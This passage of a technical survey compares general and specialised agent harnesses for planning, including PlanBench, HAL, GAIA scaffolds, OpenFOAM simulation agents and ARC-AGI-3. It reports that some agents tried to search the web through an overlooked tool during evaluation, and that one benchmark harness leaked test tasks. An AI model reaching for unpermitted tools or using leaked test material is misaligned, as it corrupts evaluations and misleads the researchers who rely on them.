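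Hand-written advice can also be wrong. According to *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014), the organisers of the previous competition, in 2000, disqualified SHOP2's predecessor because errors in its domain knowledge led it to produce plans that didn't solve the problems.

But general planners also take human work, since somebody has to describe the domain to them. The SHOP2 team contributed a complicated transport domain to the 2002 contest. They found it fairly straightforward to write in SHOP2's own format, but needed several months to work out how to write it in PDDL so that other planners could attempt it. An agent that reads ordinary language removes much of this translation work, but somebody still has to state the rules.

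### Language models on planning problems

Language models did very badly when they were first tested on problems of this kind. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University built PlanBench, a set of tests in which a model reads a description of a small planning problem and writes a plan, and software checks whether the plan works. Many of the problems come from Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks. In 2023 the group reported that GPT-4, the best model it tested, produced a working plan about 12% of the time on average. Models did even worse when the researchers renamed the objects and actions in a familiar domain, which suggested that the models relied on recognising the words.

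Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that language models can't plan by themselves. In 2024 they proposed LLM-Modulo, a design in which the model suggests a plan and separate verifiers test it. If the plan fails, the software adds the errors to the prompt and the model tries again. The verifiers guarantee correctness, so an unreliable model only makes the process slower or leaves it without an answer. For problems written in PDDL, one verifier can serve every domain.

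The finding about unaided models was right for the models of 2023 but no longer holds. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared language models with leading automatic planners on 360 new problems from eight domains. These were much harder than the problems in PlanBench. Blocksworld problems in PlanBench have at most five blocks, while the new ones had up to 477. The models received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, but no tools. The planners had thirty minutes for each problem. In a second round, the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to a conventional planner.

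| Planner or model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a 2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (a standard planner) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the models' plans ran to several hundred steps. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 to training on problems that require reasoning. Nobody added a planning component for any of the eight domains, so the improvement is strong evidence that general training can supply a method that earlier models lacked.

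Familiarity with the domains could explain part of the success, but probably not most of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains even under random names, but never the other four. If it had relied mainly on recall, the random names should have hurt it more in the domains it didn't recognise. But it solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others.

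The totals combine very different results across domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about making and serving sandwiches, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On the 45 rover problems, Gemini solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Gemini also costs far more to run, because language models need clusters of specialised chips, while the conventional planners use a single processor core and often finish within seconds. A conventional planner is still the obvious choice for a company that solves the same formal scheduling problem every night, and a general agent could learn to call it as a tool.

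The written reasoning also shows how a general model can use domain-specific methods. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This well-known strategy makes sense only for stacking problems. The model chose it without a programmer's help, much as Newell and colleagues had wanted GPS to do.

### Models that write advice for planners

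A language model can also give a conventional planner the kind of knowledge that people wrote by hand in 2002. Many planners search with a heuristic function, which estimates how far a situation is from the goal so the planner can explore promising situations first. A general heuristic works in any domain, but one written for a particular domain can use facts about it, such as which tool or vehicle is likely to cause delays.

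In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp had models write these functions. They gave a model the description of a domain, some example problems, heuristics for other domains and the planner's programming interface, and asked for a heuristic in Python. They repeated the request to get several candidates, ran each on training problems and kept the best. The planner solved more problems with the resulting heuristics than with the leading general ones, including FF's well-known heuristic.

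Domain-specific knowledge therefore still improved a general planner when the planner had a complete description of the problem. However, no expert had to study each domain for weeks. The researchers designed one procedure and the model repeated it for every domain, which fits Sutton's advice to give AI systems ways of making discoveries. Mistakes are also less dangerous than they were for SHOP2's predecessor, because the planner still checks every action against the rules of the domain. A poor heuristic can waste time or prevent the planner from finding a plan, but it can't make the planner accept an invalid one.

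Models can also write more of the planner. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) compares model-written heuristics with policies, which are model-written programs that choose each action directly. Across ten domains, the policies were faster on simple problems, while search guided by the heuristics solved more complex ones. Overall, the model-written programs were competitive with conventional planners only on the easier domains. Like a workflow, a policy fixes the method in advance, and here too the fixed method did best on simple problems.

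People still do some of the design. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) applies the idea to planners that break tasks into subtasks, as SHOP2 did. Its prompt has twelve sections and includes a five-step procedure for designing a heuristic. The first step is to name the domain's bottleneck. The prompt gives detailed expert guidance, but the guidance is on how to write heuristics, and the researchers reuse it for each new domain by inserting that domain's definition.

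These methods start from a complete formal description of the domain, and they need practice problems that software can score to choose the best candidate. The kitchenware shop has neither, so its staff would have to write down their conventions and collect past requests with the correct answers before a model could write and test a refund procedure in the same way.

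## General and specialised harnesses compared across many tasks

Long and Fox could not tell how much of a planner's performance came from the planner itself and how much from its hand-written advice. Separating the two is easier with language models, because the same model can attempt the same tasks in two different harnesses. The specialised harness often does better in these comparisons, but the choice of model and general harness can change the size of its lead and sometimes reverse it.

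### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The largest collection of these comparisons is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or HAL (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). The team tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) covering web browsing, programming, scientific research and customer service. They recorded 21,730 runs, each a single attempt at one task, for about $40,000. In the conference version (2026), they say they chose the benchmarks from a list of 30, looking for tasks that measure the skill they are meant to measure.

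For most benchmarks, the team used a specialised harness that earlier researchers had written. The team also wrote a general harness, in which the model makes or revises a plan every four steps and can take up to 200 steps. The model has a standard set of tools: web search, a browser, a Python interpreter, a command line and a file editor. The general harness stays the same across benchmarks apart from small additions, such as the required answer format.

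Four benchmarks have results for several models in both kinds of harness:

- CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code behind a published scientific paper. The agent has to install it, run it and answer questions about the results. The specialised harness, CORE-Agent, has prompts written for this kind of job.
- SWE-bench Verified Mini is a selection of 50 bugs from SWE-bench. Its specialised harness, SWE-Agent, gives the model custom commands for editing code.
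- ScienceAgentBench contains 102 data analysis tasks. In its Self-Debug harness, the model writes a program and then repairs it in a loop.
- GAIA asks questions that require web searches, file reading and reasoning. Its specialised harness is Open Deep Research, Hugging Face's research agent.

The table gives accuracy and total cost for four models that ran in both harnesses on all four benchmarks.

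| Benchmark | Harness | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini (high effort) | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | CORE-Agent | 35.6%, $73 | 33.3%, $107 | 26.7%, $61 | 17.8%, $25 |
| | General | 31.1%, $57 | 22.2%, $58 | 35.6%, $45 | 8.9%, $5 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | SWE-Agent | 50.0%, $403 | 44.0%, $394 | 50.0%, $248 | 24.0%, $12 |
| | General | 26.0%, $117 | 2.0%, $52 | 2.0%, $32 | 10.0%, $30 |
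| ScienceAgentBench | Self-Debug | 22.6%, $7 | 24.5%, $7 | 27.4%, $11 | 15.7%, $2 |
| | General | 10.8%, $41 | 6.9%, $69 | 21.6%, $76 | 1.0%, $56 |
| GAIA | Open Deep Research | 37.0%, $415 | 50.3%, $110 | 55.8%, $185 | 28.5%, $77 |
| | General | 56.4%, $131 | 49.7%, $74 | 54.5%, $59 | 36.4%, $29 |

Kapoor and colleagues found that CORE-Agent scored higher than the general harness in 9 of 12 comparisons, and SWE-Agent did so in 11 of 12. They conclude that general harnesses give up substantial accuracy to work everywhere. Self-Debug also outscored the general harness in all seven combinations of model and settings tested with both. On GAIA, however, the general harness scored higher in six of nine comparisons. The team left these runs out of its main analysis because it had not run the general harness with every model.

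Neither type of harness was consistently cheaper. The general harness cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons on CORE-Bench and SWE-bench, though HAL overstates SWE-Agent's costs by ignoring discounts for text that a model has already processed. On ScienceAgentBench, the general harness cost 3 to 27 times as much as the specialised one with the same model, and got worse results.

On SWE-bench, OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 fixed between 0% and 6% of the bugs in the general harness, while Anthropic's Claude models fixed between 24% and 46%. The o3 run cost $586 and fixed none. In SWE-Agent, the same OpenAI models fixed 44% to 54%, about as many as Claude. Since they could fix bugs there, the general harness probably had a fault or suited them badly. That would make SWE-Agent's lead a poor measure of the benefit of planning designed for software repair.

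### The customer-service harness that had seen the test

Kapoor and colleagues had also planned a comparison on TAU-bench Airline, in which an agent changes and books flights for simulated customers under an airline's rules. The benchmark's official code included a specialised harness that put example conversations into the prompt. The team spent about $1,000 running it with several models. They then used Docent, which uses language models to search agents' records for particular kinds of behaviour, and found that the file of examples contained tasks from the test.

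This is data leakage, because the agents had received test material along with their instructions. The faulty file came from the benchmark's developers, and nobody would have noticed the leak from the scores alone. The team discarded every result from that harness.

TAU-bench was the only customer-service benchmark in HAL, and the only remaining results on it are for the general harness. They range from 10% for DeepSeek R1 to 56% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. HAL therefore has no valid comparison of general and specialised harnesses for work like the kitchenware shop's refunds, where local rules matter most.

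### A second general harness on CORE-Bench

In late 2025 the researcher Nicholas Carlini sent the HAL team a new result for CORE-Bench. Carlini had run Claude Opus 4.5 in an updated harness that used the general coding agent Claude Code. The leaderboard's pages *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code* give these results for the same model:

| Harness | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HAL's general harness | 33.3% | $127 |
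| CORE-Agent (specialised) | 42.2% | $169 |
| Claude Code | 77.8% | $87 |

CORE-Agent led one general harness by 9 points but trailed another by 36, and the second also cost about half as much as CORE-Agent. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the HAL team spent three days checking the result and corrected some grading errors by hand, which raised the score further. The leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page now describes the benchmark as solved.

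Claude Code did not help every model. The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% with it and 51.1% with CORE-Agent. Reproducing a paper is also mostly installing and running code, which is close to what Claude Code was made for, and Carlini's updated version may have contained instructions for the benchmark. Even so, CORE-Agent's earlier wins showed that it was better than the particular general harness HAL used, and they don't prove that reproducing scientific papers requires a purpose-built harness.

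### Do harnesses matter more than models?

In *Just a Wrapper?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) used HAL's public results for 18 models to estimate how much harnesses matter overall. They asked what explains an agent's accuracy after accounting for its cost and benchmark.

They began by converting each accuracy *p* to a logit:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

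This scale gives more weight to changes near the top and bottom. A rise from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%, because the last few failures are usually the hardest to remove. They then fitted a regression, an equation that predicts one quantity from others:

logit(*p*) = *a* + *b* · ln(cost) + benchmark effect + error

Cost and benchmark together explained about 52% of the variation (an adjusted R² of 0.519, which includes a penalty for each extra term). In separate follow-up analyses, adding a term for each harness improved the fit more than adding a term for each model. The terms were added in stages because most specialised harnesses appear on only one benchmark, so an easy set of tasks could otherwise make a harness look better than it is.

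The regression does not show that a company should care more about its harness than its model. It measures accuracy at a given price, and stronger models often cost more, so price already reflects some of the difference between models. The SWE-Agent term only has to fit SWE-bench, while the GPT-4.1 term has to fit every benchmark with a single number, even if GPT-4.1 is good at web research and bad at data analysis. The result also depends on which harnesses are in the sample. The near-zero scores on SWE-bench add a lot of variation between harnesses, whatever caused them. Gundlach and colleagues call their work a first pass, and they had Claude Opus carry out and review the analysis under their direction.

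IBM's Exgentic benchmark produced almost the opposite result. It ran five harnesses in six environments, and the choice of model explained 28.2% of the variation in performance while the choice of harness explained 0.6%, according to the blog post *scaffolding myth* (2026). The two findings are compatible because harnesses explain more of the variation when they differ more from one another. Exgentic compared general harnesses in environments that were new to them, while most of HAL's harnesses were written for a particular benchmark.

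### Cost gaps and harnesses that suit some models

Gundlach and colleagues also found that in the strongest cases a specialised harness matched the general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so switching harnesses in those cases would cut costs by as much as two years of progress.

That figure compares the cheapest run that reaches a given accuracy in each harness, and the two runs may use different models. On ScienceAgentBench, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 12.8% in the Self-Debug harness for $0.19, while the cheapest run to score above 10% in the general harness used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and cost $41. Most of that difference could come from the model, but HAL has no result for Gemini 2.0 Flash in the general harness on this benchmark to check this against. When both harnesses use the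 same model, the largest cost gap on the benchmark is the factor of 27 for DeepSeek V3.

A more important finding for anyone designing an agent is that a harness can help one model and hurt another. On GAIA, moving from the general harness to Open Deep Research raised Claude Opus 4 from 30.3% to 57.6% and lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 56.4% to 37.0%. Of any two models, the one that does better in the general harness has only about a 58% chance of also doing better in Open Deep Research, and 50% would mean no relationship. Rankings on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, were much more stable between the two harnesses.

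HAL's web-browsing results show something similar for two specialised harnesses. GPT-5 and o3 each scored about 10 points higher in SeeAct, which works from screenshots, than in Browser-Use, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10 points lower in SeeAct. Kapoor and colleagues describe this as a split between OpenAI's models and Anthropic's, but GPT-4.1 did better in Browser-Use, so a model's developer doesn't reliably predict which harness suits it.

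A harness that works well for one model is therefore not evidence of what the domain requires. If reproducing a paper required CORE-Agent's way of working, CORE-Agent should have helped every model that lacked it, but o4-mini at high effort scored 9 points higher without it.

### Harnesses tuned to a benchmark

A harness is overfitted when its design raises the score on one benchmark without helping on other tasks of the same kind. This can happen without cheating, when developers run the benchmark, look at the failures, change a prompt or a tool, and keep the changes that raise the score. Some of these changes will fix real weaknesses, but others will fit peculiarities of the benchmark's tasks, such as a common file layout or the way the questions are worded.

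Gundlach and colleagues warn that HAL's specialised harnesses may have this problem. The risk is greatest where the same researchers wrote both the benchmark and the harness, as with CORE-Bench, ScienceAgentBench and the programming benchmark USACO. The leak in TAU-bench is an extreme case. HAL did not run the same harnesses on new tasks from the same domain, such as papers published after the harness was finished, which would be a fair check.

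Harnesses called "specialised" also vary widely, and Gundlach and colleagues observe that many are quite general in design. SWE-Agent has special commands for editing code but no knowledge of any particular company's software. A loop that repairs a program after an error would be useful in almost any programming job. Some of the specialised harnesses' advantage may come from features that a better general harness would also have.

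Chance also affects these comparisons, because testing was so expensive that Kapoor and colleagues ran most combinations only once. On a benchmark of 50 tasks, an agent that succeeds half the time has a standard error of about 7 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07). A difference of two or three tasks between two harnesses could therefore easily be chance, though 11 wins out of 12 is hard to attribute to luck. All of HAL's paired results also use models from 2025, which are now old.

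### Three ways to organise planning, with newer models

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested newer models and repeated each task. It compared three harnesses, none made for a particular domain, so it shows how much the general organisation of planning can matter by itself.

The simple harness was a plain agent loop. In the planner-then-executor harness, the model writes a plan without using tools, then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out. This is close to the "plan and solve" method that Chase found too general in 2024. In the multi-agent harness, one model plays three roles: a planner lists the next steps, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater judges the answer and can send it back for a revised plan.

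Starace ran five models on 139 GAIA questions, 53 from the easiest level and 86 from the middle level. Each model attempted each question three times in each harness. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error. Before collecting the data, Starace published the hypotheses, including a prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness.

The table shows accuracy on the middle level, excluding runs that ended because of a fault in Anthropic's API. The fault affected only Claude models in the two more structured harnesses.

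| Model | Simple loop | Planner-then-executor | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 25% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 71% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 82% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 86% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 82% | 78% |

Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, had the largest gap, at 28 points. The gap falls to 14 points if the faulty runs count as failures. On the easiest questions, Opus showed almost no gap once those runs were removed. Starace concludes that the prediction failed and that the effect of the harness is "not guaranteed to shrink as models improve".

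Most of the evidence for that conclusion comes from comparisons with the simple loop, which had different tools. Its agent had to operate a web browser page by page, while the other two harnesses had a text editor and a search tool, usually the one built by the model's provider. The simple loop made an average of 22 tool calls per middle-level question, compared with 9 for the multi-agent harness and 6 for planner-then-executor. Some of that difference could come from clumsy browsing rather than planning.

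The two structured harnesses had identical tools, and Starace calls the comparison between them the clean one. For the Claude models, its results are different. The gap was 26 points for Haiku, the weakest, but only 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, and those two gaps could be due to chance. Within this family, the stronger models did depend less on how their planning was organised. Gemini is the main counterevidence. It is one of the strongest models in the study, but it scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor than with the multi-agent harness.

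To control costs, Starace also ran every harness with the models' reasoning mode turned off. Reasoning mode lets a model work through a problem at length before it acts. This is partly planning, so a separate planning stage may have helped more in this study than it would in normal use.

Planning in advance helped some models. Gemini with planner-then-executor was the most accurate combination on the middle level and also the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer, compared with $1.20 for Sonnet in the multi-agent harness. Planner-then-executor did not do especially well on questions with attached documents, though there were only 16 of them. Starace had predicted that it would, because the order of operations seemed likely to matter there.

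These results weaken the case for specialisation in HAL. Two general harnesses with the same tools can differ by 11 or 26 points for one model, so a specialised harness that beats a general one by a similar margin may just be organised in a way that suits the model better.

### The size of the differences and their causes

Averaged over all the models and settings tested with both kinds of harness, HAL's specialised harnesses scored about 26 points higher than the general one on SWE-bench, 13 points higher on ScienceAgentBench and 5 points higher on CORE-Bench, but about 6 points lower on GAIA. Starace cites a gain similar to the largest of these from Pimpale and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little work on the harness and 62% with a lot. These differences are large enough that a company should try more than one harness before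 deciding what a model can do, but they vary too much to predict the gain from building a harness for a new domain.

The averages also don't show which part of a harness helped, because CORE-Agent and HAL's general harness differ in their prompts, tools and control logic. A general agent could use the same advice or tools, so only a gain from the fixed order of steps would support Chase's original argument for custom architectures.

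Kapoor and colleagues looked for causes in the records of 1,634 runs on three benchmarks. Agents that checked their work, for instance by writing tests or comparing search results, were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Agents that recovered from a mistake were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. Both habits are useful in any domain. But checking may also be easier on easy tasks, so these figures don't prove that adding a checking step would raise the score.

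The team says that to establish this, they would have to save the state of the agent and its environment at each failure, correct the error and replay the run from there, which they did not have the resources to do. Investigating the cause with an ablation takes fewer resources, and researchers working on engineering simulation and unfamiliar games have used ablations to test individual parts of their agents.

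## Removing one component at a time: engineering simulation and unfamiliar games

Two studies from autumn 2026 each started with a general coding agent and changed one component at a time. Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, studied engineering simulation and concluded that domain knowledge is the only thing engineers still have to supply. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, worked mostly on unfamiliar games and found that an agent can have the information it needs and still not use it reliably.

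### What a simulation agent does

Engineers often simulate how air or water will flow around a design before they build it. OpenFOAM, a free program for this, divides the space into a mesh of small cells and calculates quantities such as speed and pressure in each cell over time. The engineer describes the problem in text files that give the starting values, the conditions at the edges of the space, the properties of the fluid, the mesh, the time steps and the numerical methods. A typical project has six or seven files with 300 to 600 lines in total, according to *CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025).

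The files depend on one another. For example, if the mesh has a boundary called "inlet", the files for speed and pressure each need a condition for it. Some mistakes stop the program with an error message, while others let it finish with a wrong answer.

A simulation agent turns a request in ordinary language into these files, builds the mesh and runs the solver, the program that calculates the flow. Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues (2025) built a specialised one, Foam-Agent, which divides the work among six separately prompted roles. An architect finds similar examples and lists the files to write, a meshing agent builds the mesh, and an input writer writes each file after the ones it depends on. A runner starts the simulation. If it fails, a reviewer reads the errors and proposes corrections. Once it succeeds, a visualisation agent draws the results. The examples come from four indexes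 of OpenFOAM's official tutorials, which are complete working projects included with the software.

FoamBench, the part of CFDLLMBench that uses OpenFOAM, has a basic set of 110 cases. Somasekharan and colleagues made them by changing boundary conditions and other values in 11 OpenFOAM tutorials. Shi and Zhang ran four general coding agents, without separate roles or a search index, on these cases and compared the results with Foam-Agent's published score.

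| System | Model | FoamBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Foam-Agent (specialised) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.4% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 92.5% |
| CodeWhale | DeepSeek V4 | 89.3% |
| OpenCode | Qwen3.5-Plus | 77.2% |

On five smaller sets of simulation tasks, the best general agent tied with the specialised system on four and beat it by one task on the other. One tie was on 15 problems for COMSOL, a commercial simulation package, where each solved only five.

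### Tutorials, reflection and repair

Shi and Zhang then tested individual components on FoamBench, using Claude Code with Opus 4.6.

| Configuration | Cases solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No tutorials | 89 | 80.9% |
| Tutorials optional | 102 | 92.7% |
| Tutorials required (the standard setup) | 106 | 96.4% |
| Standard setup plus scripted reflection | 106 | 96.4% |
| Standard setup, at most 2 OpenFOAM commands | 79 | 71.8% |
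| At most 3 commands | 85 | 77.3% |
| At most 5 commands | 99 | 90.0% |
| At most 10 commands | 106 | 96.4% |

With optional tutorials, the agent could open any case from a list, while with required tutorials it had to read the relevant case before writing anything. Making the tutorials available produced a gain of 13 cases, and requiring the agent to read them added four more.

Tutorials helped less on other tasks. On 45 tasks from SimBench, which uses a simulator for mechanical systems, optional tutorials made no difference and required ones added three successes. Shi and Zhang suggest that the hard part was deciding how to model the system, which examples of correct syntax don't teach. On a set of 12 other physics problems, the agent succeeded every time without tutorials.

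Scripted reflection is an instruction to review the files critically before running the solver. Earlier specialised systems relied on reviewers of this kind, but adding the instruction didn't change the score. Shi and Zhang attribute this to current models already reviewing their work. Another possible explanation is that their standard prompt already tells the agent to compare its plan with the tutorial on a checklist and to check the files against each other before each run. Because the experiment only added one more request to check, it doesn't show how the model would do with none.

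The limits on commands test how much the agent benefits from trying again after an error. Shi and Zhang treat two commands as "no repair", since a normal case needs one command to build the mesh and one to run the solver. But even when nothing goes wrong, some cases need extra commands to mark out regions or set starting values, so a limit of two rules them out. Part of the rise from 71.8% to 96.4% comes from allowing those extra commands rather than from repairs, and the figures don't show how large that part is.

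Foam-Agent's own ablations give better evidence that repair matters. Its reviewer raised the share of completed runs from about 50% to more than 80%. Writing the files in dependency order raised completion from 48.2% to 56.4% in one test without the reviewer, but made little difference with it, because the reviewer fixed the same mistakes later. Components can therefore substitute for one another, so the benefit of adding one depends on which others are present. A general coding agent already reads error messages and tries again, so it has the component that contributed most to Foam-Agent.

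### What the 96.4% and 88.2% measure

Without tutorials, the general agent's 80.9% is lower than Foam-Agent's 88.2%. Foam-Agent had the tutorials in its indexes, so the two agents didn't have equal information, but the result still means that the general agent's lead depends on having the tutorials too.

The two scores also seem to count different things. Yue and colleagues define their 88.2% as the share of simulations that ran successfully, whether or not the answers were right. Shi and Zhang state that they counted a FoamBench case only if the calculated values were close enough to a reference solution. CFDLLMBench measures closeness with a normalised error:

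error (%) = 100 × Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ*y*²

Here *y* is the reference value at each point and *ŷ* is the agent's value. A result counts as accurate if the error is at most 10%. When Somasekharan and colleagues applied this standard to Foam-Agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 83.6% of its runs finished but only 33.6% were also accurate.

If Shi and Zhang scored their runs as they describe, the general agent leads by about 63 points, rather than the 8 in the headline comparison, and by 47 points even without tutorials. The comparison still would not show what caused the lead, because the agents' models are almost two years apart. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet had raised Foam-Agent's completion rate from 59.1% to 88.2%, so a 2026 model might substantially raise Foam-Agent's accuracy too. Shi and Zhang acknowledge this and leave the test for future work. They also never added separate roles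 to their own agent, so their claim that such roles contribute little rests on comparisons where the model also changed.

Each configuration ran only once, so the four-case difference between optional and required tutorials could be luck. The 17-case difference between no tutorials and required tutorials is too large to be luck. The 110 cases also come from only 11 tutorials, so one misunderstanding can make several related cases fail.

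### The engineering judgement in the prompt

Shi and Zhang's FoamBench prompt contains several pages of advice about OpenFOAM, although they describe their setup as free of simulation-specific scaffolding. The agent must read every file in the closest tutorial, copy that tutorial, and change only what the request specifies. The advice also covers cases where the agent should not fix the pressure at the inlet even though the request gives an inlet pressure, because the other conditions already determine the flow and adding another would prevent a solution.

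Some of the advice closely fits the test. One instruction is to keep a water depth of 0.009 metres around a bump even if the request is for uniform starting conditions, and one of FoamBench's 11 tutorials is shallow water flowing over a square bump. The advice also includes a warning that changing the mesh will make the case fail evaluation. The general agent may therefore be overfitted to the benchmark, which was also a concern with HAL's specialised harnesses.

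Shi and Zhang admit that the setup involves some engineering, and report that ignoring any of the prompt's main principles brought back the failures that had motivated specialised agents. The prompt is therefore a custom component, a written procedure like those the SkillsBench benchmark tests across many fields. The study supports replacing a workflow with a general harness and a good procedure, which is close to Chase's position in 2026, but it doesn't show that the procedure is unnecessary. The runs without tutorials used a more basic prompt, so they probably lost much of this advice as well, and the instructions may explain part of the 15.5-point gain.

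*A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the instructions alone. It reports runs of OpenCode with the model MiniMax-M2.1 on nine FoamBench tasks from outside the basic set. All nine resemble OpenFOAM tutorials, which the agent could find on the computer. With OpenCode's default prompt, the agent completed four tasks. With a prompt that told it to look for a similar tutorial first, make small edits and use the error logs, it completed all nine, and seven of the results were accurate. It also used fewer tokens, because it edited existing files instead of writing new ones.

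The same instructions helped much less on four tasks that required a new mesh around an obstacle. MiniMax-M2.1 produced a usable mesh in only one, and in another it copied a tutorial's mesh and left the cylinder in the wrong place. GPT-5.2 completed all four with either prompt. Instructions were enough when the agent had failed to consult an example close to the answer, but the agent needed a better model when it couldn't construct the geometry. These results are only suggestive because the two sets had just nine and four tasks, with one run of each.

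### Where specialised simulation agents may still help

Shi and Zhang expect specialised agents to remain useful in three situations, none of which they tested. A task may need a tool or programming interface that a general harness can't access. A company may want separate roles because they match how its staff divide and review the work. And a small specialised agent may do as well as a large general model at lower cost.

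The need for a special tool is a weak reason to keep the whole workflow, because a general agent can use the tool and still plan the work itself. Yue and colleagues have already split Foam-Agent into functions that other agents can call, and had the code editor Cursor use them to run a full simulation of the flow around a wing section. Separate roles are easier to defend if they let an engineer approve the mesh before an expensive simulation starts, as the shop's supervisor approves large refunds. A firm that runs thousands of similar simulations could also recover the cost of building a specialised system, but one that runs a few different ones probably couldn't.

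### One agent for puzzles, mazes and command-line work

Rodionov's main test, ARC-AGI-3, has no equivalent of the OpenFOAM tutorials, which can contain most of the answer to a FoamBench case. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the benchmark in March. An agent plays small visual puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. It isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to try actions, work out what they do, decide what would count as winning and then plan how to win. Each game has several levels, which build on earlier ones. People can solve every game without training, while the best models scored below 1% when the benchmark appeared.

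The score rewards efficiency as well as success. For a completed level, it is roughly

(actions a good human player needed / actions the agent used)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more.

Rodionov also used AGI Maze and Terminal-Bench. In AGI Maze, the agent must find a key, a treasure and the exit of a labyrinth that may contain rivers and pits. Terminal-Bench has 89 practical tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The agent was Codex plus a short control script, and its code, prompts and tools stayed the same in all three environments. Each environment came with its own description, which for ARC-AGI-3 covered levels, restarts and how to send actions, but not the rules of any particular game.

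Rodionov tested two models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each at two levels of reasoning effort, and usually ran each configuration three times. He removed five entire runs after finding that agents had tried to search the web through a tool he had overlooked. Agents did this in only 15 of 8,424 task attempts, but a single successful search could have given an agent outside help.

### An instruction to stop and report

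The standard agent had the instruction "Continue working until you have completed your task." The alternative agent was told to continue only while it could proceed confidently. If it met a problem, an ambiguity or anything unexpected, it had to stop and report before taking further action.

The control script replied to the report with a fixed message that reminded the agent of its goal, suggested rereading the description if necessary, and repeated the instruction. No person read the report. The standard agent received the same reminder if it stopped early. The only change was when the agent was supposed to stop.

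The table shows average ARC-AGI-3 scores for these two versions and two game-specific ones. The figures in brackets show token use in millions, weighted so that an output token counts as one, a new input token as one sixth and a reused input token as one sixtieth.

| Model and effort | Standard agent | Stop-and-report | Stop-and-report with scripted resets | Game-specific agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
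| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% (9.4) | 34.9% (14.2) | 45.9% (42.2) | 53.2% (64.1) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% (16.1) | 52.4% (20.2) | 61.4% (45.5) | 71.1% (63.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% (16.3) | 77.3% (16.6) | 84.6% (18.4) | 92.2% (27.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% (15.3) | 91.0% (18.0) | 93.3% (18.9) | 97.9% (26.3) |

The stop-and-report instruction raised the average score by 1.37 to 7.29 points, depending on the configuration. The evidence is strongest for GPT-5.5 at high effort, where the worst run with the instruction beat the best run without it. In the other three configurations, scores with and without the instruction overlap. At extra high effort, GPT-5.5's three runs with the instruction scored 58.5%, 49.5% and 49.1%, so its small average gain depends on the 58.5% run.

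Rodionov had developed the instruction by experimenting on ARC-AGI-3, so AGI Maze is a fairer test. On AGI Maze, the instruction raised the average score in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.23 points, and lowered it by 0.20 points in the eighth. On Terminal-Bench, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.50 points to a gain of 2.25, or about two tasks either way. The instruction seems to help in unfamiliar games and to matter little in ordinary computer work, perhaps because a coding model has already learned when to reconsider there.

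It also made the agent more expensive, by 2% to 52% on ARC-AGI-3 and by about 7% to 40% on AGI Maze. The gains could come from extra computation, since writing a report and then resuming gives the model more opportunity to reason. The higher cost could also result from better play, since an agent that reaches more levels has more work to do. Rodionov doesn't separate these explanations. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol at extra high effort suggests that extra computation isn't the full explanation, since the score rose by 6.5 points while the cost rose by only 2%.

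### Moving the reset rule into code

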